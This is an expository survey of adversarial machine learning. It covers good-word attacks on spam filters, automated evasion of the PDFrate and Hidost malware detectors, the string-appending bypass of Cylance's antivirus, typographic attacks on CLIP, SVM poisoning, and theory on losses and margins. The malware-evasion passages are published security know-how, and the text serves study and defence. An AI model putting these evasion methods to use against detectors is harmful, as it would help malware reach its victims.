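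A compromise between few and many features does not necessarily protect against both kinds of attacker. In the opening example, suppose the designer keeps the 90 weak features but gives them a weight of only 0.2. The typical score is then 5.9. The dense attacker can bring it down to 0.3, compared with 3 for the strong features alone, so the filter loses nearly all its safety against that attacker. The sparse attacker changes the strong features first and still needs only six changes, so the weak features add no protection there.

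Ten more strong features would help against both attackers. The typical score would rise to 10, the dense attacker could reduce it only to 6, and the sparse attacker would need 11 changes. But strong features that an attacker cannot easily alter are hard to find, and a designer with plenty of them would not have needed the weak ones.

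## What has happened to classifiers whose features attackers can change?

Designers of spam filters and malware detectors have mostly used whatever features predicted the label in their data. These features often predicted the label very well until attackers tried to change them.

### Harmless words in spam

A spammer who has to keep the offer in a message can still add words to it. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many harmless words it takes to get spam past a filter. They used 500,000 messages from before May 2004, which Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. The almost 290,000 features were all the words and other tokens that occurred at least ten times, plus properties of the message headers. Using so many words is sensible on ordinary mail, because words typical of legitimate messages help a filter avoid blocking those messages.

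They trained two linear filters on these features, with different objectives. Naive Bayes, then the most popular method for spam, in effect weighs each word separately by comparing how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Maximum entropy, also known as logistic regression, sets all the weights together so as to predict the labels as well as possible. With both filters set to block 10 per cent of legitimate mail in error, maximum entropy let through 31 per cent less spam. (Some of that 10 per cent came from users' labelling mistakes.)

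Maximum entropy was therefore the better filter by the usual standard, but it gave some words much larger weights. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. On this scale, the word that helped an attacker most had a weight of −0.13 under naive Bayes and −0.63 under maximum entropy. Adding words whose weights total −1 is enough to get half of the blocked spam through, and the table gives the number of words this took.

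| Attacker's access to the filter | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Without access to the filter, the attacker had to guess from public collections of text which words would help. Guessing was somewhat easier against naive Bayes, because its weights reflect word frequencies that anyone can estimate. However, the first row gives each filter's figure for the best of four collections, and the best collection for each filter was the worst for the other. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already used them so widely. Once the attacker could send test messages, the large weights of the maximum-entropy filter helped the attacker, and nine words were enough to get spam past it.

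With a tenfold increase in the penalty on squared weights, the attacker needed 60 to 100 per cent more words, but the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek thought that an even stronger penalty might make evasion harder still but reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

Frequent retraining was the only effective response Lowd and Meek found. When spammers could add up to 100 words to a message, the original naive Bayes filter blocked 63 to 87 per cent less spam than before, and the original maximum-entropy filter blocked over 99 per cent less. After retraining on messages altered in this way, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had without an attack. But Lowd and Meek assumed, without testing it, that operators can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words.

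### Two PDF detectors

Malicious PDF files usually exploit a flaw in the program that opens them. Early detectors looked for malicious scripts, but some malicious files contain no script, and attackers had learned to hide the scripts in others. Designers therefore turned to the file's structure, which a detector can measure without opening the file in a PDF reader. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) tested two such detectors in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*.

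PDFrate classifies each file by a vote of 1,000 decision trees. The open-source copy used in the tests had 135 features, such as the number of fonts, the positions of objects and details of the metadata. Hidost is an SVM with a curved boundary and 6,087 features, each of which records whether a particular object appears at a particular place in the file's structure. Hidost's designers had tried to make it hard to evade. The strongest attack they could think of raised the number of malicious files it missed from 28 to 30 in 5,000.

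An automated search found altered versions that evaded both detectors for all 500 files in the test, and running the altered files in a virtual machine confirmed that they were still malicious. On an ordinary desktop computer, the search took about 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 for Hidost.

In one example, adding pages from a harmless document lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5. The increase in the number of fonts, from 0 to 70, had the largest effect. Malware authors seldom include text, so a file without fonts in the training data was probably malicious. Added metadata helped files evade Hidost for a similar reason. Ordinary PDF software writes metadata automatically, while malware authors tend to leave it out. Of the 2,859 files that evaded Hidost, 2,507 contained added metadata. Fonts and metadata strongly predict whether a file is malicious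 but have no bearing on the damage it does. Wang and colleagues tried to capture the danger of such unnecessary features in a theorem.

Even a feature that seemed essential to the attack was easy to change. Most PDF malware relies on scripts. One of PDFrate's features is meant to count scripts by counting a keyword, but the targeted PDF reader can run a script without that keyword. Of the 16,985 files that evaded PDFrate, 10,728 had a lower keyword count than the originals.

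The results also cast doubt on Biggio and colleagues' assumption that an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from a PDF file. Among the files that evaded Hidost, 761 used only additions, 2,077 combined additions with deletions, and 21 used only deletions. Tests in which keyword counts can only rise may therefore underestimate what an attacker can do.

The detectors' features affected which attacks on one also worked on the other. For 388 of the 500 malicious files, versions made to evade Hidost without access to PDFrate also evaded PDFrate. Versions made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files. Changing a file's structure also changes the counts and positions that PDFrate measures, but the changes that fooled PDFrate had little effect on the structural features that Hidost uses.

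The search had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. It could submit any number of files, it received the detector's exact score each time, and nobody updated the detector during the search. The 500 files also exploited only two flaws, both in old versions of Adobe's reader. But even before the attack, Hidost missed 882 of the 1,384 working malicious files from which Xu and colleagues drew their sample, although its designers had reported over 99.9 per cent accuracy on their own data.

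Hiding the score would have made this search much harder, but it may not stop other attacks. In *'Security Theater'*, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) simulated attackers who learn only whether the classifier accepts an input. On ten datasets, these attackers evaded classifiers that were over 90 per cent accurate more than 95 per cent of the time on average. Their task was easier, though, because any input the classifier accepted counted as a success, whereas a malware author needs a file that still works.

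Xu and colleagues recommend removing the features that their search changed. But they suspect that nearly all the features of both detectors have the same weakness, and conclude that designers need features based on a deeper analysis of what a file's contents mean.

### A commercial detector and a game

In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber described a similar weakness in a commercial antivirus program. The program, sold by the BlackBerry-owned company Cylance, used a neural network to decide whether other programs were malicious. According to Skylight's analysis, the network used 7,000 features. Many of them depended on strings, the pieces of text inside a program file, such as error messages and menu items. Strings often reveal what a program is for, so a network trained on such features can recognise malware that nobody has seen before.

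The product also had a list of exceptions, which could override the network's decision if a file closely resembled one of a few dozen known families of programs, including a popular online game. Skylight's researchers suspected that the company had added the list to correct the detector's errors on such programs. Matching the game's entry looked too difficult because the comparison used thousands of features. But the researchers also guessed that the company had later retrained the network to recognise the game. Although this guess remains unconfirmed, adding strings from the game to a file greatly improved its score.

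Scores ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most harmless. Adding the game's strings to a password-stealing tool raised its score from −852 to 999 and left the tool working as before. The same addition succeeded for all ten programs on a published list of the most common malware in May 2019. The most effective version succeeded for 88.5 per cent of a sample of 384 malicious files.

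Other accounts give lower figures. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives a success rate of over 83 per cent for the 384 files. The CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that publishes software vulnerabilities, gives about 85 per cent in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) and adds that Cylance's own tests found 50 per cent. Even at 50 per cent, an attacker could easily find a version that works.

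BlackBerry (2019) denied that this was a universal bypass. It said this was a way past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances", which it did not specify. Skylight had run altered files on machines protected by the product, and nothing had stopped them. Within three days of the disclosure, BlackBerry had begun to distribute a fix that added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when certain features had a disproportionate influence, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

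In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on the home edition and said it could not check the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the particular strings Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough freedom to evade detection. It based this on experience with other neural networks, such as those for face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. It advised companies to keep using traditional detection methods alongside machine learning.

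### Written labels on objects

Added text can also mislead a classifier of photographs. Some image models learn from pictures and their captions instead of from a fixed list of classes. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and the model measures how similar the two lists are. Training compares each picture with its own caption and with the captions of other pictures. The loss for picture i is

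−ln(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ))

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and caption j, multiplied by a scaling constant. The loss is low when the picture matches its own caption much better than the others.

A network can lower this loss very effectively by reading text in images, and the objective does not distinguish between an object and the writing on it. Suppose a photograph shows a bakery with its name over the door, and the caption includes the name. Many other captions may mention bread, but hardly any contain this name, so a network that can read the sign will find the right caption more reliably than one that only recognises bread.

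To classify pictures with such a model, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of an apple", and chooses the class whose caption is most similar to the picture. Suppose a picture of an apple has a scaled similarity of 6 to the apple caption and 1 to an iPod caption. The model then gives "apple" a probability of 99 per cent. If a paper label with the word "iPod" raises the similarity to the iPod caption from 1 to 9, the model gives "iPod" a probability of 95 per cent, although the apple is still in full view.

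In 2021, OpenAI researchers reported that the company's CLIP model classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod. That finding doesn't show how often current models make the same error.

A designer cannot simply make the model ignore writing in a picture, because some questions depend on it. Someone who asks what a tin contains wants the model to read the label, but someone who asks what object is in the picture may not. An attacker can exploit the writing to cause errors on the second question.

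### Features an attacker has to keep

The obvious remedy is to use only features that attackers cannot change without losing what they want. Such features are conserved, meaning that every altered version of a malicious file that still does its damage has them. To find them, a designer has to alter files and check which ones still do damage. A feature that one attack left unchanged may still be one that attackers can change. The search against PDFrate changed 68 of PDFrate's 135 features, but Xu and colleagues warn that the others are not necessarily robust, since changing 68 was enough to evade the detector every time.

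PDF malware has conserved features. In experiments with four detectors, classifiers that used them were nearly as robust as classifiers retrained on altered files that still worked. Retraining on altered feature values alone is faster because it doesn't require running files, but it could give much weaker protection. The altered values may not correspond to any working file.

Relying only on conserved features can cause many false alarms, because harmless files may have them too. Suppose 100 files in a collection of 10,000 are malicious, and all 100 contain code that runs when the file opens, as do 5 per cent of the harmless files. A detector that uses only this feature catches all the malicious files but also flags 495 harmless ones. Flagging only those files that also contain no fonts might remove most of these false alarms, but an attacker could then escape detection by adding a font.

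Conserved features are harder to find in spam, where a synonym can often replace a word that looked essential.

### Monotone classifiers

A designer can also keep features that attackers are able to change but restrict their effect to one direction. A classifier is monotone if raising its features never lowers the score:

g(x′) ≥ g(x) whenever x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every feature i

Adding features to an input never lowers the score a monotone classifier gives it. If a high score means "malicious", an attacker who can only add features therefore cannot make a flagged input pass. A linear classifier is monotone when none of its weights is negative, as in classifiers A and B, and the designer can enforce this during training.

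The designer can make the earlier four-word filter monotone by setting its two negative weights, for "agenda" and "minutes", to zero. A message with "prize" and "urgent" then scores 2 whether or not the spammer adds those words.

The change makes the filter somewhat less accurate. A school committee might send a legitimate email about its annual prize that contains all four words. The original filter gave such an email −0.5 and delivered it. The monotone filter gives it 2, the same score as the spam, so no threshold can block one and deliver the other. A monotone classifier cannot count the presence of something as evidence that an input is harmless. How much accuracy it loses depends on how much the original classifier relied on such evidence.

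Monotonicity doesn't protect against an attacker who can also delete content, and 73 per cent of the files that evaded Hidost involved at least one deletion. A linear classifier is safe whatever the attacker's budget only if no feature the attacker can raise has a negative weight and no feature the attacker can lower has a positive one. Any feature the attacker can both raise and lower must therefore have a weight of zero. Across the files that evaded PDFrate, 39 of the 68 altered features changed in both directions, so a linear detector that followed this rule would have to ignore at least those 39.

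Combining the two remedies gives a more useful guarantee. Suppose each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the attacker can add any feature and remove any except those in a conserved set C. If no weight is negative, the lowest score the attacker can reach is

b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, summed over the features in C

The designer can therefore calculate which malicious inputs the classifier will catch whatever the attacker does. If a spammer had to keep "prize" but could drop "urgent", the message's lowest possible score would be 1 (the offset of −1 plus the weight of 2 for "prize"), so the monotone filter would still block it. The features outside C can only add to the score, so they help catch attackers who don't bother to remove them, though they may also cause more false alarms.

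A detector that was monotone in its string features would have withstood the attack on Cylance, which only added strings. But it could not have learned from those strings that the game was harmless, so the company would have needed another way to avoid blocking the game. It could have used an exact fingerprint of the game's program file, which changes if anything is added to the file. It would then need a new fingerprint for every update of every popular program that its detector wrongly flagged.

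## Can the loss function itself create the opening?

Better features would have helped Cylance and the PDF detectors. But a classifier with good features can still be easy to attack because of the loss that training minimises.

### One distant training point

The hinge loss has no upper limit, so an attacker who can add training data has a reason to plant an example far from all the others.

Suppose a filter has one feature x and no offset. Its training set has ten spam messages at x = 1 and ten legitimate ones at x = −1. A soft-margin SVM with C = 1 gives x a weight of 1 and classifies all 20 correctly. An attacker then adds one message at x = 25 with the label "legitimate". At a weight of 1, this message has a hinge loss of 26, and the objective is 26.5. At a weight of −0.04, its loss is zero and the original messages have a loss of 1.04 each, so the objective is about 20.8. Training therefore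 selects the negative weight, and the filter misclassifies all 20 original messages. At a weight of 1, the planted message contributes as much to the gradient of the loss as 25 mislabelled messages at x = 1.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) automated the search for a harmful training point. Their simulated attacker copies an example, flips its label and moves it in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the trained SVM's hinge loss on a separate set of examples. For a linear SVM, this loss can keep growing as the point moves farther away, so they stopped the search when the point got too far from the training data.

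They tried this on three pairs of MNIST digits, with a linear SVM trained on 100 images. In the runs they show, a single added image raised the error rate from between 2 and 5 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent. Reversing the label without moving the image did much less harm. (The poisoning attack on LASSO's feature selection needed 75 PDF files to reach a similar error rate, though it faced a larger training set.)

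The training set had only a hundred images, and the results varied a good deal between runs. The attacker also knew the training data and chose the label of the planted image. Biggio and colleagues note that a spammer can send any message but cannot make users label it as the attack requires.

The obvious reply is to cap the loss, for instance at 1:

min(1, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)))

With the loss capped, the objective in the example is 1.5 at a weight of 1, however far away the planted message lies, and 20 at a weight of −0.04. Training therefore keeps the right weight, and the attacker would need 20 such messages to reverse it. These figures are only arithmetic, as Biggio and colleagues did not test a capped loss. A cap also makes training harder. The capped loss is flat for badly misclassified examples, so they no longer affect the weights, even when no attacker planted them, and gradient descent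 can settle on a poor solution. Limiting the range of each feature is simpler. If the filter treated every value above 1 as 1, the planted message would count as one ordinary labelling mistake.

### Features that the loss leaves unused

Most neural network classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability the network gives the correct class. With two classes, it is the same as the logistic loss. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 99.9 per cent has a loss of about 0.001. If it reaches that probability using one feature, learning everything else that distinguishes the classes can reduce the loss by only about 0.001.

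*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) explains this in terms of information. With ten equally common classes, the label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If one pixel encodes the class, it supplies all 3.3 bits, and the shape of the digit adds no further information. Cross-entropy rewards the network for the information in the features it uses but does not penalise it for ignoring other features that carry the same information.

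To find out what information networks leave unused, they built one that can run backwards. It converts an image into as many numbers as the image has pixel values, uses a few of them as class scores and ignores the rest. They combined the class scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second one but had exactly the class scores of the first. This worked for handwritten digits and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An approximate version of the method worked on a standard ResNet, so the weakness is not limited to reversible networks.

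The ignored numbers contained almost everything needed to recognise a digit. A separate classifier trained on them alone misclassified 0.34 per cent of test images, compared with 0.39 per cent for the class scores.

The repair that Jacobsen and colleagues propose makes this second classifier part of the objective:

−ln p_used(y) + ln p_ignored(y)

Here p_used(y) is the probability that the class scores give to the correct class, and p_ignored(y) is the probability that the second classifier gives to it. Training adjusts the second classifier to make the expression as large as possible and the main network to make it as small as possible. The main network therefore has to remove information about the label from the numbers it ignores. A further term favours independence between the two sets of numbers. With this objective, the error rate of a classifier trained on the ignored numbers rose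 to 27.7 per cent, while that of the class scores stayed at 0.38 per cent. Guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time, so the ignored numbers still contained much of the information about the label.

A theorem in the paper supports the method under three assumptions: the ignored numbers contain no information about the label, the attacker's changes do not add any, and the two sets of numbers reveal no more together than separately. The proof shows that the class scores keep all the information about the label that remains in the altered inputs. The theorem as stated is stronger, with the scores keeping as much of this information as the original inputs had. That cannot hold in general, because an attacker may destroy some of that information.

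They tested the repair by adding a second clue to the MNIST training images that always identified the digit. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge encoded the digit, and the test images lacked this pixel. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture, and the test images paired digits and textures at random. The table gives error rates on the test images.

| Network and objective | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
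|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Reversible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Reversible network, changed objective | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's headline improvements of 38 and 28 percentage points come from comparing the last row with the ResNet. On the same network, the new objective improves the results by 22 and 14 points. Removing one pixel still made the repaired network misclassify a third of the digits.

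The hinge loss has the same problem as cross-entropy. It is exactly zero once every score reaches 1, so it also stops driving further learning. After that, the outcome depends on the regulariser, which in an SVM favours spreading weight across features that carry the same information. Training on more detailed labels may also help, because a single feature is less likely to be enough to predict them.

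### Constancy within a fixed distance

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the same answer for every permitted change to an example. This is sensible only if no permitted change alters the true label. Suppose a designer trains a spam filter to keep its verdict when any five words change. Five words may be enough to turn a friendly note into a fraud, and a spammer who starts from the note can rely on the filter to label the fraud legitimate.

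*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If the training budget exceeds ε*(x), the objective penalises the classifier for giving the changed input its new, correct label. If the budget is smaller, larger changes that preserve the true label may still fool the classifier. No budget avoids both errors unless the distance measure always puts inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. Finding such a measure is as hard as classification itself, because it would be enough to classify any input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

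The usual norms are far from this ideal. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and found that random noise of the same Euclidean size left the bird easy to recognise.

The same group had first attacked robust classifiers in this way a year earlier, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). They altered MNIST test images, each towards a similar-looking training image of another digit. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack succeeded if it changed the label people gave. Tramèr and colleagues extended the test to larger changes. On the successful images, they checked how often various networks agreed with the new human label. The adversarially trained network in the table was trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale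 from 0 to 1.

| Permitted change | Images that people relabelled | Undefended network agrees | Adversarially trained network agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (26 on average), by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

Only the middle row tests the adversarially trained network within its own budget, and that row uses just 21 images, of which the undefended network got seven right. The first row's figure of 55 successes also conflicts with the counts in the 2020 paper, where people kept the old label for 34 of the 100 images and reached no consensus on 18, leaving at most 48 successes. The 2019 text gives 48, although its table lists 55.

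The comparison with undefended networks is also weaker than it looks. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network agreed with people on 54 per cent of the successful sparse attacks and none of the dense ones, which is no better than the adversarially trained network. The claim that robust training makes matters worse therefore depends on the choice of undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues support it better with a separate experiment, in which they trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the budget rose. Even budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat.

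Their most striking result concerns a network that is provably robust on 87 per cent of test images, meaning that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter its correct answer. On the 100 images from the automated attack at that limit, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63 per cent. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. People relabelled 88 per cent of these, and the network agreed with them on 12 per cent. These disagreements don't contradict the proof, because it guarantees the original label even for images that people now label differently.

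Ordinary accuracy does not reveal the problem because a classifier can score well using features in the dataset that are too robust. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good indicator of an 8. Nearly all pixels are close to 0 or 1, so changing them by 0.4 hardly affects this count, even though it can turn the image into a different digit.

A small variation on the Tsipras model shows how training comes to prefer such a feature. Suppose the sign of x₁ defines the true label, but x₁ is only 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, x₂, is 1 or −1 and happens to agree with the label in 95 per cent of the collected data. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.6 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. Each unit of weight on either feature lets the attacker subtract 0.6 from the score for the correct class, but a unit on x₁ adds only 0.5 to that score, while a unit on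 x₂ adds 0.9 on average. Adversarial training therefore drops x₁, even though it defines the label, and keeps x₂. The resulting classifier has a measured robust accuracy of 95 per cent.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on both dense changes and slightly rotated and shifted digits. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network. The evidence comes almost entirely from MNIST, which they chose because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes. A per-pixel budget of 0.3 is far larger than the budgets used for photographs, where researchers usually study changes that people can barely see. With budgets that small, the danger is mostly in the future. In spam and malware, by contrast, a few changed words or lines of code can easily alter the true label.

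### Cross-entropy and the offset

Another criticism of cross-entropy is that it gives poor margins. This seems to contradict a known theorem. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent on separable data approaches the hard-margin SVM for losses such as the logistic and the exponential.

Under the exponential loss, an example with a score of 20 changes the weights about 22,000 times less than one with a score of 10. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary therefore come to determine the direction of the weight vector, as they do in an SVM. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that this result holds for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of the score, and fails for losses with heavier tails.

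Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) claim in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* that the margin can still be far below the best possible one. For example, suppose the training data are a positive example at (11, 1) and a negative one at (9, 1). The SVM uses weights (1, 0) and an offset of −10, which gives a margin of 1. Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches weights (1, −5) and an offset of −5. The points still score 1 and −1, but the weight vector has length √26, so the margin is only 0.196.

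Both claims are right, because the theorem is about classifiers without an offset. Designers usually add one by giving every example an extra feature that always equals 1, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the theorem with this option. But the offset then counts as another weight, so gradient descent approaches the solution that minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the SVM minimises ‖w‖² alone. Soudry and colleagues note this difference themselves.

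In the example, the second feature is always 1 in training, so it acts like the offset. Training splits the required −10 equally between its weight and the offset, as it would between the weights of two words that always occur together. The second feature has no bearing on the label, but an attacker can change it, and raising it by 0.2 brings the positive example to the boundary. The edge pixels in the experiment by Izmailov and colleagues may be a similar case.

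Nar and colleagues give a general bound. Suppose the training points have the same fixed position Δₖ along each of several directions at right angles to one another. Scale the weights so that the closest scores of the two classes differ by 2. If γ is the SVM's margin and B is the learned offset, then

margin ≤ 1 / √(1/γ² + B² Σₖ Δₖ²)

In the example this is 1/√(1 + 25), or 0.196. They conclude that the margin is more likely to be poor when the data vary in fewer directions, since the sum then has more terms. This doesn't follow, because B may shrink as the sum grows. With nine constant features instead of one, the offset and the nine weights are −1 each, and the margin rises to 0.32. (A dense attacker would still benefit, because the ∞-norm distance falls from 0.17 to 0.10.)

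The step from this bound to neural networks is also doubtful. Nar and colleagues treat the outputs of a network's second-to-last layer as its features, and prove that under certain conditions these all lie on one line through the origin. In that case every Δₖ is zero, and the bound implies no loss of margin. A loss requires features confined to a line or plane that misses the origin. The features in their experiments did vary in few directions, but that alone does not show that they meet this condition.

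For a linear classifier, the simplest repair is to subtract the average from each feature before training. The two points become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and gradient descent recovers the margin of 1. Nar and colleagues propose differential training, which computes the loss on differences between examples of opposite classes:

Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(1 + e^(−w·(xᵢ − zⱼ)))

where xᵢ runs over the positive examples and zⱼ over the negative ones. The offset and any constant feature cancel out of the differences. They prove that gradient descent on this loss does approach the SVM's direction, after which the designer sets the offset halfway between the classes.

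This version did not give large margins for neural networks, so Nar and colleagues switched to a squared loss on the differences between scores. They tested it on CIFAR-10 pictures of planes and horses. Accuracy on unmodified test images was 94.65 per cent, compared with 93.65 per cent for cross-entropy, and two standard attacks needed much larger changes to cause errors. But the new method both paired the examples and replaced the logarithm with a square. The experiment does not separate the effects of these changes, so it is weak evidence that the treatment of the offset was to blame. Nar and colleagues expect other common losses to have the same problem.

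### Surrogate losses under attack

Designers want few errors, but the number of errors changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Training therefore minimises a surrogate, such as the hinge loss or cross-entropy. A surrogate is consistent if driving it towards its minimum also drives the error rate towards its minimum. The common surrogates are consistent on ordinary data. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) examines what happens when an attacker may change each input.

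No convex loss, including the hinge loss and cross-entropy, is consistent under attack for every distribution of data. In the known counterexample, both classes are equally common and spread evenly over the same ball, whose radius equals the attacker's budget. Nothing distinguishes the classes, so a classifier can do no better than give everything the same label and be wrong half the time. A classifier that scores 0.01 everywhere except at the exact centre, where it scores −0.01, has an error rate of 100 per cent under attack, because the attacker can move any positive example to the centre and nearly all negative examples are misclassified without being moved. Yet its average worst-case hinge loss is 1.01, close to the minimum of 1.

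The capped loss from the poisoning example does not have this flaw. It is 1 on average for the bad classifier and only 0.5 for a classifier that scores 1 everywhere. In general, a loss φ is consistent under attack for every distribution exactly when some score α satisfies

½(φ(α) + φ(−α)) < φ(0)

The average of a convex loss's values at α and −α is never below its value at zero. For losses where this average does fall below the value at zero for some α, Frank proves that the excess error under attack is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss. The constant is 2 for the capped loss, so bringing the surrogate loss within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees an error rate under attack within 2 percentage points of the best possible.

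Designers need not abandon convex losses because of this counterexample, which Frank describes as atypical. When the data distribution is smooth enough, a convex loss fails only if essentially different classifiers are equally good under attack. This happens in the ball, where labelling everything positive is as good as labelling everything negative.

These guarantees also assume that training can choose any function, while a real designer picks a particular type, such as linear classifiers. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) therefore develops bounds for the type of classifier in use. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) cites a 2012 result that the classifier with the lowest convex surrogate loss can be wrong almost all the time, even when another classifier of the same type is almost always right. The poisoned filter is a small example. Minimising the hinge loss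 made it wrong on 20 of its 21 training messages, although a weight of 1 would have been wrong only on the planted one.

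## Does margin maximisation also make neural networks fragile?

In a linear classifier, the margin is a distance from the inputs to the decision boundary, so a larger margin always gives some protection. Gradient descent also favours large margins in many neural networks. But a network's margin is measured relative to the size of its parameters, and it can be large even when the boundary lies close to the data.

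### What a network's margin measures

Most of the theory concerns two-layer ReLU networks, which add up the outputs of many neurons:

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Each neuron computes a linear score, replaces a negative score with zero (the ReLU step) and multiplies the result by vⱼ. The list of all the parameters is called θ. Doubling every parameter multiplies the output by four and leaves every decision unchanged. A network is called homogeneous if scaling all its parameters by a positive factor multiplies its output by a fixed power of that factor, as it does here.

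Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, restate a theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky about homogeneous networks. It assumes the logistic or exponential loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the direction of θ converges to that of a point satisfying the first-order conditions for

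minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

This is the hard-margin SVM's problem with the network's parameters in place of w. For a linear classifier without an offset, gradient descent reaches the SVM's solution. For a network, the theorem guarantees only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions, which may not be a minimum. Even at the true minimum, training points can lie close to the decision boundary in input space.

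Suppose the inputs have d = 10,000 features and form k = 100 clusters, 50 positive and 50 negative. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another, and each has length √d = 100. Three networks give every positive centre a score of 1 and every negative centre a score of −1:

- The averaging network has one neuron per class, with weights proportional to the sum of that class's centres.
- The second network has one neuron per cluster, with weights proportional to that cluster's centre.
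- The third network also has one neuron per cluster, but an offset keeps each neuron at zero until the input's component along its centre exceeds half the centre's length.

The table gives the lowest value of the objective for each design and how large a Euclidean change the design withstands when the input is a cluster centre.

| Network | ½‖θ‖² | Withstands changes below |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.14 | 10 |
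| One neuron per cluster | 1 | 14 |
| One neuron per cluster, with offsets | 100 | 50 |

The averaging network is about 700 times better than the third network by the objective, but it withstands changes only a fifth as large. Sharing a neuron among 50 clusters saves a lot of weight, and the offsets needed for robustness are large.

### Why averaging is fragile

Let S₊ be the sum of the positive centres and S₋ the sum of the negative ones. Apart from a constant factor, the averaging network's score is

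max(0, S₊·x) − max(0, S₋·x)

At a positive centre, the first term is d and the second is zero. Suppose the attacker subtracts c times every positive centre and adds c times every negative one. Each class has k/2 centres, so the first term falls to d − ckd/2 and the second rises to ckd/2. The score is then d(1 − ck), which reaches zero at c = 1/k. The change consists of k pieces at right angles, each of length √d/k, so its total length is

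√k × √d/k = √(d/k)

In the example this is 10. The attack lowers the input's component along its own centre by only 1 per cent.

In the third network, the neuron for cluster j computes μⱼ·x − d/2, where μⱼ is the cluster's centre. At a centre, this value is d/2 for the cluster's own neuron and −d/2 for all the others. Moving the input a distance r from the centre changes each value by at most r√d, so none changes sign while r is below √d/2, or 50. The centres are √(2d) = 141 apart, so no classifier can withstand changes of more than about 71 at every centre.

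Giving each cluster its own neuron is not enough to prevent fragility without the offsets. In the second network, an attacker can raise each of the 50 opposing neurons to about 2 per cent of its full output, which together cancels the input's own neuron. This takes a change of length only 14.

The averaging network also does no better than a linear classifier. The hard-margin SVM for the same centres uses weights proportional to S₊ − S₋ and has a margin of exactly 10. Random noise would not reveal the weakness of either model, just as it would not reveal classifier B's.

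### What training finds

Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow leads to fragile networks even when robust ones exist. Their training examples all have length √d and are nearly at right angles, with any labels as long as neither class is too small. A two-layer network with one neuron per example can fit such data and withstand input changes of order √d. But for every network that satisfies the first-order conditions of the margin problem, a change of order √(d/m) is enough to flip its decision on any training example, where m is the number of examples. For 2,500 examples exactly at right angles in 10,000 dimensions, √(d/m) is 2, while a robust network could withstand changes of about 25.

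The harmful direction is the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. The same change therefore works on every example, with its sign depending on the example's class. Because the direction depends only on the data, the change also works on any other two-layer network that gradient flow might reach from that data, whatever the network's width or starting weights.

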